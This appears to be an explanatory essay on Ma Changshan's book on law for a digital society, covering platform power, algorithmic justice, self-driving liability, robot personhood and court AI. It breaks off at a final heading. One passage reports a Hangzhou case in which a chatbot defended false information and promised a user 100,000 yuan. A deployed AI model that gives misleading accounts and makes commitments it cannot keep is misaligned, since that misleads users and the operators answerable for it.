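# Ma Changshan's "Towards Law for a Digital Society" (迈向数字社会的法律)

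## What is the book, and where did it come from?

*Towards Law for a Digital Society* (迈向数字社会的法律) is a monograph by Ma Changshan (马长山), a legal theorist at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai. Ma argues that modern law developed alongside industrial society and must change for a digital society (数字社会), in which data, networks and algorithms organise much of work, trade, government and private life. An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows to turn data into a result, such as a ranking, a price or a decision about a person.

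Law Press China (法律出版社) appears to have published the book in about 2021. Its ISBN, length and any later edition are unconfirmed, and neither the text nor a table of contents could be obtained. This account therefore relies on articles Ma published before and after the book, and on a lecture he gave under its title in March 2021. Where an idea is known only from an article, the account names that article, because Ma may have revised or dropped the idea when he wrote the book.

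### Ma and his discipline

JXUST's *Professor Ma Changshan, East China University of Political Science and Law professor* (2023) lists the posts Ma held when he gave a guest lecture at Jiangxi University of Science and Technology in December 2023. He was editor-in-chief of his university's law journal and of the *Digital Law Review*, directed the university's institute for digital law, chaired the digital law association of the Shanghai Law Society and was a vice-president of the national association for legal theory. These posts put him in a position to influence the field by organising it and publishing other people's work, as well as through his own writing. Nanchang University's *Professor Ma Changshan from East China University of Political Science and Law* (2023) summarises a talk he gave there the day before the JXUST lecture, on how law can restrain digital power.

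His state research grants give a rough idea of how he came to the subject. In 2018 he held one to study social governance, or how the state, organisations and citizens share the task of keeping order, and how to put it on a legal footing. A later and larger grant, apparently from 2020 judging by its reference number, was for the legal governance of digital society and the reform of legislation. He kept his earlier interest in how far the state should reach into society, and returned to it in his writing on platforms, the companies that run marketplaces, payment systems and social networks.

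Sun Yat-sen University (2020), in its training plan for master's students, defines legal theory (法理学, or 法学理论 as a degree subject) as a basic discipline that takes justice as its theme and studies the frameworks, principles and concepts that apply to every branch of law. The university also gives it the political task of supplying theory for building a "socialist rule-of-law state". A claim in legal theory therefore applies to contract, criminal and administrative law alike. When Ma says that digital life has outgrown modern law, he means the concepts these branches share, so amending a few statutes would not solve the problem he describes.

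Many specialists drew a milder conclusion from the same facts. Zhang Shouwen of Peking University works on economic law, the branch through which the state guides and regulates the economy. Zhang (2021), in *数字经济与经济法的理论拓展* (roughly, "The Digital Economy and the Extension of Economic Law Theory"), published in January 2021, two months before Ma's lecture, held that the digital economy leaves the basic principles of his field unchanged and affects only particular theories within it. Yet his list of what has changed closely resembles Ma's: economic life now takes place in more than one kind of space, platforms have become central actors, and conduct increasingly takes the form of information. The two disagree about how deep the change goes, which can't be settled by listing new technologies.

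### Why digital change was a live subject in China

By the time the book appeared, people in China dealt with algorithms throughout the day. A Chinese text published in translation by CSIS, a Washington think tank, mentions online shopping, news, credit, performance management at work, AI-assisted sentencing, biometric identification and security monitoring. One common complaint was that sellers used what they knew about regular customers to charge them more. Legislators first responded through the E-Commerce Law and the consumer protection law, then passed the Personal Information Protection Law in August 2021.

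The platforms had been causing legal trouble for some years before that. Ma (2018), in *智能互联网时代的法律变革* ("Legal Change in the Age of the Intelligent Internet"), drew on several of these disputes. In January 2015 Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, clashed publicly with the State Administration for Industry and Commerce, then the market regulator, over counterfeit goods. The dispute raised the questions of whether fakes were an online or an offline problem and whether the regulator or Taobao should stop them. Huawei and Tencent fought over data, as did Alibaba and the delivery company SF Express. No statute clearly assigned ownership of the data, so judges in such disputes tended to rely on unfair competition or trade secret rules.

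The criminal courts faced a harder case in Kuaibo, a company whose video software let users share files directly with one another. The courts held the company responsible for obscene videos on its network, and lawyers came to treat the case as the standard example of criminal law being applied to how a platform operates. Ma objected that the judges distinguished between sharing among users and caching files but did not assess the two separately, and so did not take into account that sharing software is neutral in itself.

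Meanwhile the state was giving the platforms public duties. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the Counter-Terrorism Law and other regulations, they had to verify users' identities, review content and help the authorities enforce the law. Article 286 of the Criminal Law made it an offence to refuse such duties. The platforms also ran something much like a legal system of their own. They wrote rules, punished users who broke them and, by Ma's account, handled hundreds of thousands of disputes a year.

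The official courts were also changing. Under the heading of smart courts (智慧法院), they moved filing, evidence and case management onto digital systems and tried out software to assist judges. Internet courts go further, hearing disputes that arise online and conducting the hearings online too. The first opened in 2017 in Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters. Ma was lukewarm about it in 2018. He noted that, unlike China's maritime and intellectual property courts, it had neither a system of its own nor a clear remit, and that questions of jurisdiction, appeal and enforcement were still open. Part of the difficulty was that the ordinary rules of procedure assign a case to a court by place and level, and online conduct often has no obvious place.

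Automation had reached public administration as well. Ma (2023), in *数字公民的身份确认及权利保障* ("Confirming the Identity and Protecting the Rights of Digital Citizens"), describes a lorry driver from Cangzhou who stopped at a checkpoint in Tangshan in April 2021. The satellite positioning unit in his lorry had gone offline, so he could not prove that he had taken his rest breaks. Officials impounded the lorry and fined him 2,000 yuan. Ma is troubled that the driver had no chance to object before officials penalised him. One case cannot show how common this was, but it does show why jurists with little interest in computers began to care about them.

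### The articles behind the book

The Chinese jurist Yu Shengfeng saw a historic break in law before Ma did. In *全球信息化秩序下的法律革命* ("The Legal Revolution under the Global Information Order", 2013), Yu argued that each great invention had remade law. In Yu's account, writing made codes possible, standard coinage gave rise to the idea of debt, and double-entry bookkeeping prepared the way for company and financial law. Information technology would turn a legal order built since the eighteenth century around matter and energy into one built around information. Ma quotes that last claim in his 2018 article and builds his own proposals on it. A year later, Yu Chengfeng made a related case in *人工智能时代的范式转移与法律变革* ("Paradigm Shift and Legal Change in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", 2019), with more weight on intellectual property and on the large information companies that control it across borders.

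In his 2018 article, Ma wrote of the "intelligent internet" (智能互联网), a network in which smart devices, people and cloud services gather, analyse and use information together. He described the coming legal change as a move from industrial to "information" society, and "digital society" was not yet his central idea. The verb he used for that move, 迈向 ("to stride towards"), also opens the book's title. The article is as broad as a book plan, beginning with the places where existing law fails, going on to changes in legal values, legal relationships and legal acts, and ending with remedies. It is therefore the best available guide to how the monograph might be organised, though the resemblance does not prove that he reused it.

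Two narrower themes followed, human rights and the courts. Southeast University's *人权研究热点专题(三)*, a digest of work published from January 2018 to June 2021, includes the thesis associated with Ma that digital human rights begin a fourth generation of human rights. In a 2020 article, Ma asked how artificial intelligence affects judging and where its use should stop.

| Date and journal | Question | Main claim | Relation to the book |
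|---|---|---|---|
| Ma, 2018, 法学研究 (*Chinese Journal of Law*) | What does the intelligent internet do to existing law? | Legal values, relationships and acts are all changing, so legal rules must change with them | Earlier work on the same theme; not confirmed as a chapter |
| Ma's human rights thesis, in print by June 2021; journal unconfirmed | Does digital life alter the form of human rights? | Digital human rights begin a fourth generation | Earlier work on the same theme; not confirmed as a chapter |
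| Ma's article on judicial AI, 2020, 法学研究 | How far can artificial intelligence reshape the courts? | Courts are moving towards "visible justice", but hard cases set limits | Earlier work on the same theme; not confirmed as a chapter |
| Ma, 2023, 法学研究 | What is the legal position of a citizen who also exists as data? | The law should recognise digital citizens and protect their rights | Later than the book, so not a source for it |

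Chinese legal scholars often build monographs out of journal articles, so the book probably overlaps with Ma's articles. The 2023 article is weaker evidence of the book's contents than the others. In it Ma proposes amending the Resident Identity Card Law and broadening the constitutional meaning of "citizen", and nothing shows that he had reached those proposals by 2021.

### The Tongji lecture

The closest thing to a statement of the book's thesis from the time is a lecture Ma gave at Tongji University in Shanghai on the evening of 19 March 2021. Tongji Law School advertised the lecture in *Law Towards A Digital Society* (2021) and a week later published a short English summary, *Prof.MA Changshan Delivered a Lecture on Law Towards a Digital Society* (2021). Neither notice mentions a book.

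According to the summary, Ma named three conditions of the digital era: dual space, two attributes and human-machine coordination. Together these amount to a new type of justice that breaks through the framework of "modern legal physics". The quoted phrase is almost certainly a mistranslation of 法理 (legal theory). Ma said the break is both a crisis for modern law and the impetus to reform it. Jiang Huiling, the dean, agreed in his closing remarks that digital society had shaken academic law and also saw an opportunity in it.

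The summary leaves out the reasoning, and its claim that social conditions "become" a type of justice is odd. Presumably Ma meant that the conditions call for a new idea of justice, one that modern legal theory cannot accommodate. His articles explain the terms. Dual space (双层空间) means physical and online space that shape each other, so that most conduct takes place in both. Human-machine coordination covers acts that a person and an automated system carry out between them, as when a self-driving car returns control to its driver in an emergency. The two attributes are the biological and digital sides of a human being.

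That third idea seems to be the newest. Ma's three features of the age in 2018 were dual space, the coexistence of people and machines, and the dominance of algorithms. By the time of the lecture, Ma had replaced the dominance of algorithms with the two attributes, which moves some of the attention from the technology to the person.

Ma develops the point in the 2023 article. He argues that a person's digital side, unlike a reflection in a mirror, stays behind when the person walks away. One biological self may also have several digital selves, scattered in fragments among the companies and agencies that process the data, and the person can neither see them clearly nor control them. Influence runs both ways, as when a customer asks a platform to delete her data or the platform uses its recommendations to steer her. Yet in Ma's account, the two existing legal capacities, for holding rights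 and for exercising them, reflect only the biological side. Someone who is fully competent legally may still lack the digital means to take part in social life, so Ma thinks people also need a digital capacity.

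## Why does Ma argue that modern law no longer fits?

The digital capacity that Ma proposed in 2023 makes sense only if the law's older concepts cannot be extended to cover digital life. He argued most fully that they cannot in his 2018 article on the intelligent internet, and the steps below follow that article.

### Three features and three failures

Ma first argues that farming and industry greatly extended what people could do, but only within the natural, physical world. The internet added a second space, where people trade, make friends, spread rumours and steal, and Ma calls the two together "dual space".

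The next feature is that people and machines act together. A machine that learns from data takes over judgement as well as physical work, so Ma thinks it is no longer just a tool. He concedes that the machines of 2018 replaced only simple, repetitive work, so this part of his argument is largely a forecast. The dominance of algorithms, however, was already visible. Companies used records of people's past behaviour to predict what they would do next, and set prices and offers accordingly. In Ma's account, data is wealth, and those who control the algorithms can set terms for everyone else.

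Ma infers from these facts that existing law fails in three ways. Its rules don't cover new interests such as virtual property, data and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically once set conditions are met. Lawyers used to encounter such novelties one at a time, but now many appear at once and spread fast. Ma doubts that legislators and judges can keep up by amending laws, interpreting them broadly or drawing analogies.

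Ma thinks that even where a rule applies, the reasoning behind it often fails to explain the result. Someone who steals a player's in-game equipment commits a computer offence, although what the player has lost looks like property. Contract lawyers look for an offer and an acceptance, but a smart contract is carried out automatically and neither side can alter it afterwards.

The remaining failure is that courts' jurisdiction depends on territory. Police investigations are also divided by territory, and Ma says they solve few online frauds, at high cost. He contrasts this with the European Union's data protection regulation, which he reads as applying across borders according to whose data is at stake.

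A legislature could resolve some of these complaints without a new theory of law. It could name a court to settle jurisdiction, and widen the definition of property to cover game equipment. The smart contract is a better example for Ma, though a contract lawyer could reply that the parties agreed when they chose to run the program.

### Changes in values, relations and acts

Ma expects the changes to affect the law's values first, and names three kinds of justice. Data justice concerns who may hold and use data that everyone produces but few people control. It also covers how data is interpreted, because analysts choose what to clean, combine and weight, and can draw different conclusions from the same records. Code justice starts from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law". Programmers decide how much privacy or anonymity a service allows by default, so they make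 rules for people who never chose them to do so. Algorithmic justice (算法正义) requires automated decisions to be free of unfair bias and open to explanation and audit. Ma's example is a ride-hailing app that charges big spenders more and gives small spenders less chance of getting a car.

The categories overlap, since that app raises all three problems. They also depart less from modern justice than the rest of the article suggests. Ma himself calls them new members of its "family", and the demand for unbiased, explained decisions is close to what administrative lawyers already ask of officials.

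His account of legal relations is more original. He argues that software can change who is entitled to what before any legislature has considered the matter. Ride-hailing apps brought unlicensed cabs into ordinary use, replaced fixed fares with peak pricing and put app users ahead of people waiting at the kerb. Ticket-buying programs let their users jump the queue. The government had to respond afterwards. There are also new objects of rights, including data and algorithms, and new subjects, the most important of which is the platform.

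Ma traces the platforms' power to two sources. A marketplace needs order, so its operator writes the terms of trade, and users must accept them all or stay away. The state also lacks the time and technical skill to supervise so many transactions, so it makes platforms responsible for much of the checking, which gives them power over the people they check. A platform therefore has near-legislative power when it makes rules, near-executive power when it penalises users, and near-judicial power when it settles their disputes. Software can merge these functions. Ma draws here on Yu Shengfeng, who observed that code makes, carries out and adjudicates its own rules in one operation, so constitutional lawyers can't apply their usual remedy of separating powers.

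Ma calls this private power (私权力), and thinks it turns the old opposition between state and society into a three-way contest with shifting alliances. Public power and private rights may combine against the platforms to prevent monopoly and protect consumers. The state and the platforms may combine to contain the public, in the name of growth and stability. Platforms and their users may also combine against the state, over taxes or market freedom. According to Nanchang University's summary of his 2023 lecture, Ma again treated government, platforms and society as the three parties, and called the platforms "gatekeepers".

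The scheme explains why more regulation may not give users more freedom, since each new duty can also increase a platform's power. But it doesn't show that existing law is powerless. Courts can still overrule platforms, and contract, consumer and competition law offer ways to restrain them. Ma would need to show that these checks fail for a deeper reason than weak enforcement.

The last group of changes concerns legal acts, meaning conduct with legal effect. A person's purpose can be hard to discern online. Ma describes traders who fill their baskets with a competitor's stock for the November sales, then empty them afterwards. Machine learning makes purpose even harder to judge. When criminals train a program to get past the picture tests that protect online accounts, and the program develops its own method, Ma asks whether the result expresses their will or the machine's. Lawyers can still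 ask what the criminals knew or should have known, but that test depends on people being able to roughly foresee what their tools will do.

### A self-driving crash

Ma's best example combines these problems. Suppose a car is driving itself when its software mistakes a cyclist for part of the roadside. The car sounds an alarm, returns control to the owner one second before impact, and hits the cyclist. The maker, the software developer, the programmers and the owner are all possible defendants.

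Fault is hard to assign. The owner had only a second to react. Hundreds or thousands of programmers may have written the software, and they keep changing it. The developer may have followed normal practice, and the maker may have bought the software from another company. Ma cites the German writer Christoph Kucklick's warning that everyone might face a claim without anyone bearing responsibility.

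Intention is just as hard to establish if the car had to choose whom to hit. Ma asks whether such a system should favour passengers or pedestrians, and the few or the many. Whoever decided this set a general rule in advance, with no particular victim in mind. Causation is also hard to assign, because the misreading, the late alarm and the owner's slow reaction may all have been necessary for the crash. Ma also cites researchers who doubt that engineers can ever get emergency handovers to a human to work.

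Ordinary product liability solves much of this problem. Under Chinese law, an injured person can claim against the maker or seller of a defective product without proving fault, so the cyclist doesn't have to find the programmer who made the mistake. The maker is liable for the finished car and can take up the matter with its software supplier separately. Anyone can trace a car to its manufacturer, even if, as in the worry Ma cites, nobody may be able to trace its program to a particular person or organisation.

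Chinese courts now take this approach. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court (2026) published *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, its Opinions on disputes involving artificial intelligence. Sarah Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the document is guidance for judges on applying existing law, not legislation. An Ranran (2026) describes how this works for a crash in *读懂最高法新规* ("Understanding the Supreme Court's New Rules"). The judge first divides responsibility among the parties under ordinary traffic law, then examines what caused the accident on each party's side. If a defect caused it, the victim can claim against the maker or seller.

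When a defect and a driver's mistake together cause harm in a car with driver assistance, each defendant pays a share. If the judge can't work out the shares, they pay equally. The court can also order companies to produce the vehicle's records, because when the car returns control to the driver at the last second, the victim has no other way to show what the car did. But the records don't determine when a driving decision counts as a defect. A judge could compare the car with a careful human or with the best rival system, and the two comparisons might lead to different answers.

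The rules on shared liability do not cover fully self-driving cars. Zhang Li, a law dean whom An interviewed, says this is because such a car has no driver whose mistake could be part of the cause. He thinks the people inside might still have a duty to supervise it, but would wait for experience before deciding. There is little experience so far. Zhao Wei, Cui Fucheng and Liu Chuntao (2026) report that China has admitted its first Level 3 models, which drive themselves under set conditions, through a pilot scheme. Level 4 taxis, which need no human to take over within their operating area, run in regular pilots.

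Courts have had little trouble applying the law at lower levels of automation. Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) covers a guiding case, which the Supreme People's Court publishes to guide other judges. A drunk man fitted a device to bypass his car's monitoring system and went to sleep in the passenger seat while the car drove for twenty minutes. The trial court treated him as the driver, sentenced him to a month and a half of detention and fined him 4,000 yuan.

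Criminal law looks much weaker when the system is actually driving. In *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任* ("On the Criminal Liability of Makers of Self-Driving Cars"), Pi Yong accepts that the car itself can't be a criminal. But he finds that existing offences hardly cover its maker or user either, and he wants the law to give makers new safety duties and punish serious refusals to perform them. Liu Xi (2026) reports in the *National Business Daily* article *“临危甩锅”成历史* ("Last-Minute Buck-Passing Is History") that a draft revision of the traffic law had its first reading in August 2026. The draft would similarly penalize the manufacturer or importer for traffic violations that a car commits while self-driving is active.

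Ma's argument that modern law no longer fits holds for rules about a driver's conduct, because a self-driving car has no driver to follow them. It is much weaker for compensation, where the law can base liability on the product instead.

### From new facts to new law

The crash exposes a gap in the general argument. Ma shows that modern law developed under industrial conditions and that those conditions have changed. But his conclusion that the law needs new foundations also depends on judges and legislators being unable to manage with the old ones, which he mostly asserts without showing.

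Lawyers have argued over the same step since the early days of the internet. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook compared internet law to a "law of the horse". He argued that someone who collected every case about selling horses, treating them and being kicked by them would learn less than someone who studied contract, professional negligence and injury law in general. Lessig replied in 1999 that studying internet law does offer a general lesson about how software design can regulate people alongside law, markets and social norms.

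Ma addresses the dispute in one sentence, saying that internet law is now an undeniable fact. This settles the matter too quickly, since *Digital law* (2021) treats internet law as an established academic subject but still reports disagreement over whether it is a separate branch of law. The existence of courses and statutes also doesn't answer Easterbrook, who doubted whether the subject had principles of its own.

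Ma shares some of Easterbrook's distaste for treating internet law as a separate subject. He criticises countries that build it alongside the old law, since most conduct now crosses between online and offline space, and wants a single integrated system. But he would rewrite the general rules that Easterbrook would apply.

A year after Ma's article, Liu Yanhong (2019), a law professor at Southeast University, sharply criticized this kind of reasoning in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A Critique of the Anti-Intellectual Turn in AI Legal Scholarship"). She accuses colleagues of attaching the label "AI" to whatever they already study. Some, she says, discuss theft from cash machines as a problem of the AI age, though China's first cash machine dates from 1987. Others cite the "robot killing" at a Volkswagen plant in 2015, which she regards as an ordinary industrial accident. In her view, these writers confuse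 automation, where a machine repeats a process, with autonomy, where it makes its own choices.

Liu also accuses AI scholars of inventing problems. Her main example is Sophia, the talking robot to which Saudi Arabia gave citizenship in 2017. Scholars treated this as a challenge to legal personhood, but Liu calls it a publicity stunt. Her deeper complaint is that AI scholars have abandoned legal doctrine (法教义学) for policy proposals that deal with one problem at a time. Legal doctrine is the method of working out answers from the system of existing rules and concepts, so that a solution in one place doesn't cause contradictions elsewhere. In her view, AI doesn't change the foundations of law and only raises questions about how to apply them.

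Liu doesn't name Ma in her text or notes, and she criticizes the field as a whole. Most of her examples come from criminal law. Liu Xianquan, a criminal lawyer at Ma's university whom she also doesn't name, fits her description better than Ma does. His *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷* ("Changes in Criminal Liability in the Age of AI") traces the subject from ordinary robots "yesterday" through weak AI "today" to strong AI "tomorrow".

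Much of Ma's article holds up against her criticism. The disputes over data, counterfeits and file-sharing were real and had real losers, and private power doesn't depend on machines having minds. Her criticism of his method is stronger, because Ma moves quickly from a hard case to a "revolution" without first testing what existing doctrine could do. He does not appear to have answered her directly, and the complaint has lasted. Sun Jianwei (2026), in *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學* ("How Law Journals Should Respond to Digital Law"), writes that the field is still often accused of being anti-intellectual and imaginary.

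### Will robots become legal persons?

The charge of inventing problems best fits Ma's 2018 prediction that intelligent robots would inevitably cease to be mere tools and become legal subjects. His reasons were a technical leap in their "autonomous consciousness", for which he cited no evidence, and their growing role in business and social life. Later in the article he quotes the view that one can trace a computer's errors back to the people who made decisions about its software. If that view is right, there is much less need for a new legal person to hold responsible.

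Liu raises practical objections to the idea. If a robot could hold rights, she asks, would its developer need its consent to change its code? Could anyone still own it? Insurance might pay its debts, but the money would come from people. She thinks punishing a robot makes no sense, since deleting data or rewriting a program is routine repair work.

Consciousness may not matter here, because companies are legal persons without it. Shi Guanbin (2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论* ("On the Civil Personhood of AI"), sees no obstacle in principle to AI personhood. An insurance fund could cover a robot's liabilities much as registered capital covers a company's. But he sees no urgency while existing law can cope, and would decide the question by whether personhood serves human interests. Liu objects to the comparison on the ground that a company acts through the people who run it. Shi's position is easier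 to defend, but it supports only the possibility of AI personhood, while Ma claimed it was inevitable.

Chinese law in 2026 does not recognise AI as a person. Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* ("China's First Lawsuit over a Generative AI 'Hallucination'"), report a case from the Hangzhou Internet Court. In June 2025 a chatbot gave a user surnamed Liang false information about a university campus. When he objected, it generated replies defending the information and promising him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the company behind the chatbot for 9,999 yuan. The court held that AI has no civil personality and can't declare an intention, and that the promise did not bind the company. Liang lost, and neither side appealed.

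The Supreme People's Court's Opinions take the same approach. Responsibility stays with the people and organisations that develop, provide or use a system, as Sarah Zhao notes, and claimants must normally prove fault unless a statute provides otherwise. Even the car industry's talk of a "machine driver" points to the manufacturer as the responsible party. The magazine *Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2025) reports that Feng Xingya, the head of the carmaker GAC and a deputy to the national legislature, asked for the term to be added to the traffic law to clarify who is responsible. The draft of August 2026 makes the manufacturer or importer responsible for the car.

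Still, the Hangzhou judgment supports Ma on one point. The court spared the company from no-fault product liability by classing the chatbot as a service, partly because providers can't sufficiently foresee or control what such a system generates. Ma had made the same observation about learning machines. He thought it would unsettle the law of intention, whereas the judges used it to choose between two existing liability rules.

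Some later developments also weaken Liu's argument. She dismissed copyright in AI-generated material as a false problem, on the grounds that a machine creates nothing, but the Supreme People's Court found so much disagreement on the question that it left it open. Her description of the technology is dated too. *技术不是“免责牌”* ("Technology Is No Exemption Card"), published in *People's Court Daily* (2026), describes Chinese large language models spreading into work and daily life from 2024, soon followed by disputes over cloned voices and false statements. *涉人工智能案件的审判难点及应对思路* ("Trial Difficulties and Countermeasures of Cases Involving Artificial Intelligence"), a study of 220 judgments, found that courts were unsure what duty of care developers and users owe. This is a real problem, though Liu could call it one of applying the law.

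China has no general AI law yet, though *中國人工智能立法* (2026) ("China's AI Legislation") says the country has committed to moving the drafting forward. Mei Xiaying (2025), in *人工智能立法的基本问题* ("The Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence Law"), thinks conditions are not yet fully ready for one. He argues that such a law needs its own object and method, and proposes to base it on deep-learning algorithms and the relationship between people and machines. His proposal keeps much of Ma's diagnosis without depending on robots becoming persons.

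## How does Ma want algorithms, platforms and courts to be governed?

Ma's 2018 article spends only a few lines on robot personhood. Its entire last part sets out five remedies, nearly all of which concern people and organisations that already exist. He often doesn't say who should act, so the second column below is partly inferred from the tasks he describes.

| Remedy | Who would act | Means | Problem it answers |
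|---|---|---|---|
| One body of law for online and offline conduct | Legislators, judges and legal scholars | Write digital features into general legal concepts, rules and principles | Separate internet laws and courts don't fit conduct that crosses between the two spaces |
| Regulation by code | Regulators and programmers | Turn legal rules into software and intervene in how algorithms are built | Orders from outside rarely reach technology that a platform controls |
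| Detailed self-regulation under state guidance | Platforms, with government and users | Platforms write the detailed rules; the state guides them and punishes abuses afterwards | National statutes are too slow and too general for customised online trade |
| Automated support for enforcement and courts | Courts and government agencies | Software checks identities and evidence, answers enquiries and carries out routine decisions | Enforcing the law is costly, and older machines could only repeat fixed steps |
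| Built-in risk controls | Legislators, regulators and designers | Rules on data use and liability, audits, and advance review of some programs | Loss of privacy, costly errors, malicious software and the decline of human judgement |

The single body of law is the least developed of these. Ma says it would extend modern law rather than replace it, and that nobody can design it in advance. It has to grow through experiment, as industrial law grew out of the law of farming societies. That may be true, but it gives judges no rules to apply in the meantime.

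Ma is much more specific about self-regulation. Taobao, Tencent and the ride-hailing company Didi already have rules far more detailed than any statute. Users would influence those rules by posting reviews, making complaints and helping to settle disputes, and could still go to a regulator, a court or the press. Ma even counts the platforms as a check on the state. This is hard to reconcile with his account of private power, because he would leave rule-making to the same companies whose rules worry him. He also prefers punishing abuses to preventing them, yet his risk controls include reviewing the programs of intelligent robots before anyone uses them. Advance review could be an exception for dangerous systems, but Ma doesn't say which systems would qualify.

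### From "code is law" to "law is code"

Ma wants governments to deliberately use the effect that Lessig summed up as "code is law", which occurs whether or not they intend it. He describes a turn towards "law is code" (法律即代码), in which legal rules become programs. This is the core of what he calls regulation by code (代码规制).

Ma starts with the Kuaibo case, in which the courts punished the company in the hope that it would clear obscene videos from its network. Ma calls this regulating an algorithm's results. It leaves the platform in charge of the technology, and the court has trouble gathering evidence about how the technology works. He argues that regulators have to intervene in the algorithm's design to control the algorithm itself.

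After a legislature or agency settles a rule, programmers translate it into software by turning each of its terms into a condition that a computer can test. The program then applies those conditions to every case. Suppose a statute grants a benefit to low-income households. The programmers must decide who belongs to a household, what counts as income and over what period to measure it. They settle these questions in advance for everyone, whereas an official deciding a single case could ask a superior if unsure, and the claimant could argue the point.

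Ma sees real advantages in coded law. He quotes the writer Luke Dormehl, who thinks it makes individual decisions easier to trace and check than those made by people. Ma's best evidence of the danger also comes from Dormehl. Between September 2004 and April 2007, private-sector programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system, and thousands of people were treated unfairly as a result. The programmers lacked the relevant background knowledge, and their mistakes changed the effect of the legal provisions without any legislature voting for the changes.

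Ma doesn't explain what the wrong rules were or how anyone found them. He concedes that coded rules can be opaque, inaccurate, unfair and impossible to review, but concludes that the trend is unstoppable. This is a weak answer, because even if governments will inevitably put more law into software, they can still choose which laws to translate and how carefully to test the result.

Ma's idea of algorithmic justice already includes transparency and audits. In Colorado, publishing the code would have let a specialist compare it with the statute, though few benefit claimants could have done so. An audit for bias might have missed the errors, because a wrong rule can harm every group equally. A legal audit would have been more useful, with lawyers working out the correct result for sample cases and checking that the program reached it. Even after a good audit finds a mistake, someone must correct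 the program, trace the people it harmed and pay them what they were owed.

By 2020 Ma had become less hopeful about audits. In 2018 he had cited a New York City plan for transparency, explanation and redress in the automated systems used by courts and police. In his article on judicial AI, he reported that the city's effort had failed, and added that reviewing a program may expose a bias but can rarely correct it. He now wanted legislators, scholars, lawyers and members of the public to help design the systems courts use. This addresses the Colorado problem better than audits do, since the programmers there didn't know the subject. But it doesn't settle who decides when the participants interpret a statute differently.

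### Visible justice

The 2020 article begins with the movement for access to justice (接近正义), which spread in the second half of the twentieth century. Reformers first paid for legal aid, then opened the courts to public-interest claims, and later promoted mediation and other alternatives to trial. Ma thinks these reforms achieved something but were limited by the cost of the welfare state and the constraints of physical courts. Using an image from Kafka, he says people could get near the door of the law without seeing what happened behind it.

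Ma argues that digital technology can make the court process visible, and he calls the result visible justice (可视正义). Parties can follow their case on a shared platform, attend from anywhere and review a record of each step. Ma describes four ways in which technology is reshaping the courts.

In an online hearing, parties upload evidence and appear by video instead of going to a courtroom, and in some cases they take part at different times. Ma contrasts these hearings with Foucault's account of a prison whose guards see every inmate without being seen, because he thinks everyone in an online hearing can see everyone else.

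Procedural rules also become code. Ma's main example is Shanghai's "206 system", software that assists with criminal cases from investigation to release. When police want to arrest a suspect, it warns them of missing or defective evidence. It shows prosecutors how often similar cases led to charges, and it shows judges how far a draft judgment departs from earlier ones. If a judge insists on the draft, the system refers it to the head of the division for discussion.

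Judicial decisions also come to rely on statistical models. The system's sentencing model for theft was trained on 300,000 cases, and Ma believes such a model can pool the wisdom of all the judges who decided them. The last change is in service and management. In 2019, 97.8% of Chinese courts accepted filings online and 58.2% could hold hearings online.

Ma's argument about pooled wisdom is flawed because averaging many judgments cancels errors only if the errors are independent. He thinks judges' shared professional training protects past judgments from shared bias, but shared training can also give people the same bias. An example he gives later weakens his argument too. The designers of an evidence guide for homicide drew it from just 591 Shanghai cases, decided between 2012 and 2016, and chose which years to include and how to label the files.

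Ma is also wary of the power these tools give the courts. Some courts deliver documents through a message that locks the recipient's phone until they read it, which also cuts them off from their payments and contacts. Court staff and engineers write most of the code with few outsiders involved, so they can reinterpret legal rules in ways that favour the courts. The parties may therefore see much of the process without seeing the rules inside the software.

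### The limit Ma sets

Ma concludes that algorithms can promote formal justice (形式正义) but can hardly achieve substantive justice (实质正义) in hard cases. Formal justice means applying the same rules in the same way to similar cases. Substantive justice means reaching a result that is right in the circumstances. The journal's English abstract translates the first term as "procedural justice", which is a little misleading because that phrase usually refers to a fair hearing.

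One of Ma's hard cases is Liao Dan, whose wife had kidney failure. Liao forged a hospital's payment stamp to get more than 170,000 yuan worth of treatment for her over four years. In 2012 a Beijing court convicted him of fraud but suspended his three-year sentence. Ma argues that no formula could have weighed the crime against the reason for it, because people don't agree on a fixed ranking of values.

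But judges have no fixed ranking either, and they still have to decide, so Ma needs another difference between judges and software. He gives one when he compares their mistakes. A judge's error usually affects one case and others can challenge it, whereas a program repeats its error across the whole system, and the error is harder to question because the program seems to have scientific authority. This argument is about accountability, so it would hold even if the program were as capable as the judge.

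Ma makes a similar point about appeals in China, which has four levels of court. If all four use the same algorithm, an appeal will produce the same answer and serve no purpose. If each uses its own, someone must ensure that the algorithms are equally good. The same choice arises across regions, where one algorithm would ignore local differences and several would threaten the unity of the law.

Ma also openly acknowledges that officials' instructions on a case can guide its outcome, and that judges may present political reasons in legal form, leaving little trace in the file. A model trained on the files would therefore miss part of what decided the case. Ma lists this as a limit of the technology, though some people would welcome a court system that ignored such instructions.

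Ma's doubts about what computers can do are less convincing now. He was writing about systems that relied heavily on labelled case files, and language models can now produce long discussions of circumstances and competing values. The problems of missing records and accountability remain. He concludes that AI should stay an assistant, even if it takes on more of the work. But an assistant can still put pressure on judges. If a judge knows that an unusual sentence will go to the head of the division, they have a reason to choose the usual one, even in a hard case where the unusual sentence may be right.

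A year earlier, in *热与冷* ("Hot and Cold"), Zuo Weimin (2019) of Sichuan University had described Chinese legal AI as hot in policy and scholarship but cold in the courts. At most 10 to 15 papers a year appeared on the subject before 2016, compared with 288 in 2017. But judges he interviewed in one city complained that their system for finding similar cases returned poor matches, drew on only a few provinces and had gaps of several years. Many turned to commercial search services instead. Some judges in Jiangsu said they had never used their province's much-publicised system.

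Zuo blamed a shortage of specialists, legal scholars with little training in statistics, and tools not designed for law. Published judgments were plentiful but left out the judges' deliberations, which supports Ma's worry about the files. Zuo's evidence comes from conversations, not a survey, and it describes the technology of 2018. It is still a useful corrective to the 2020 article, which takes much of its description of the Shanghai system from a book by Cui Yadong, a former president of the court that developed it.

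### What China has enacted since

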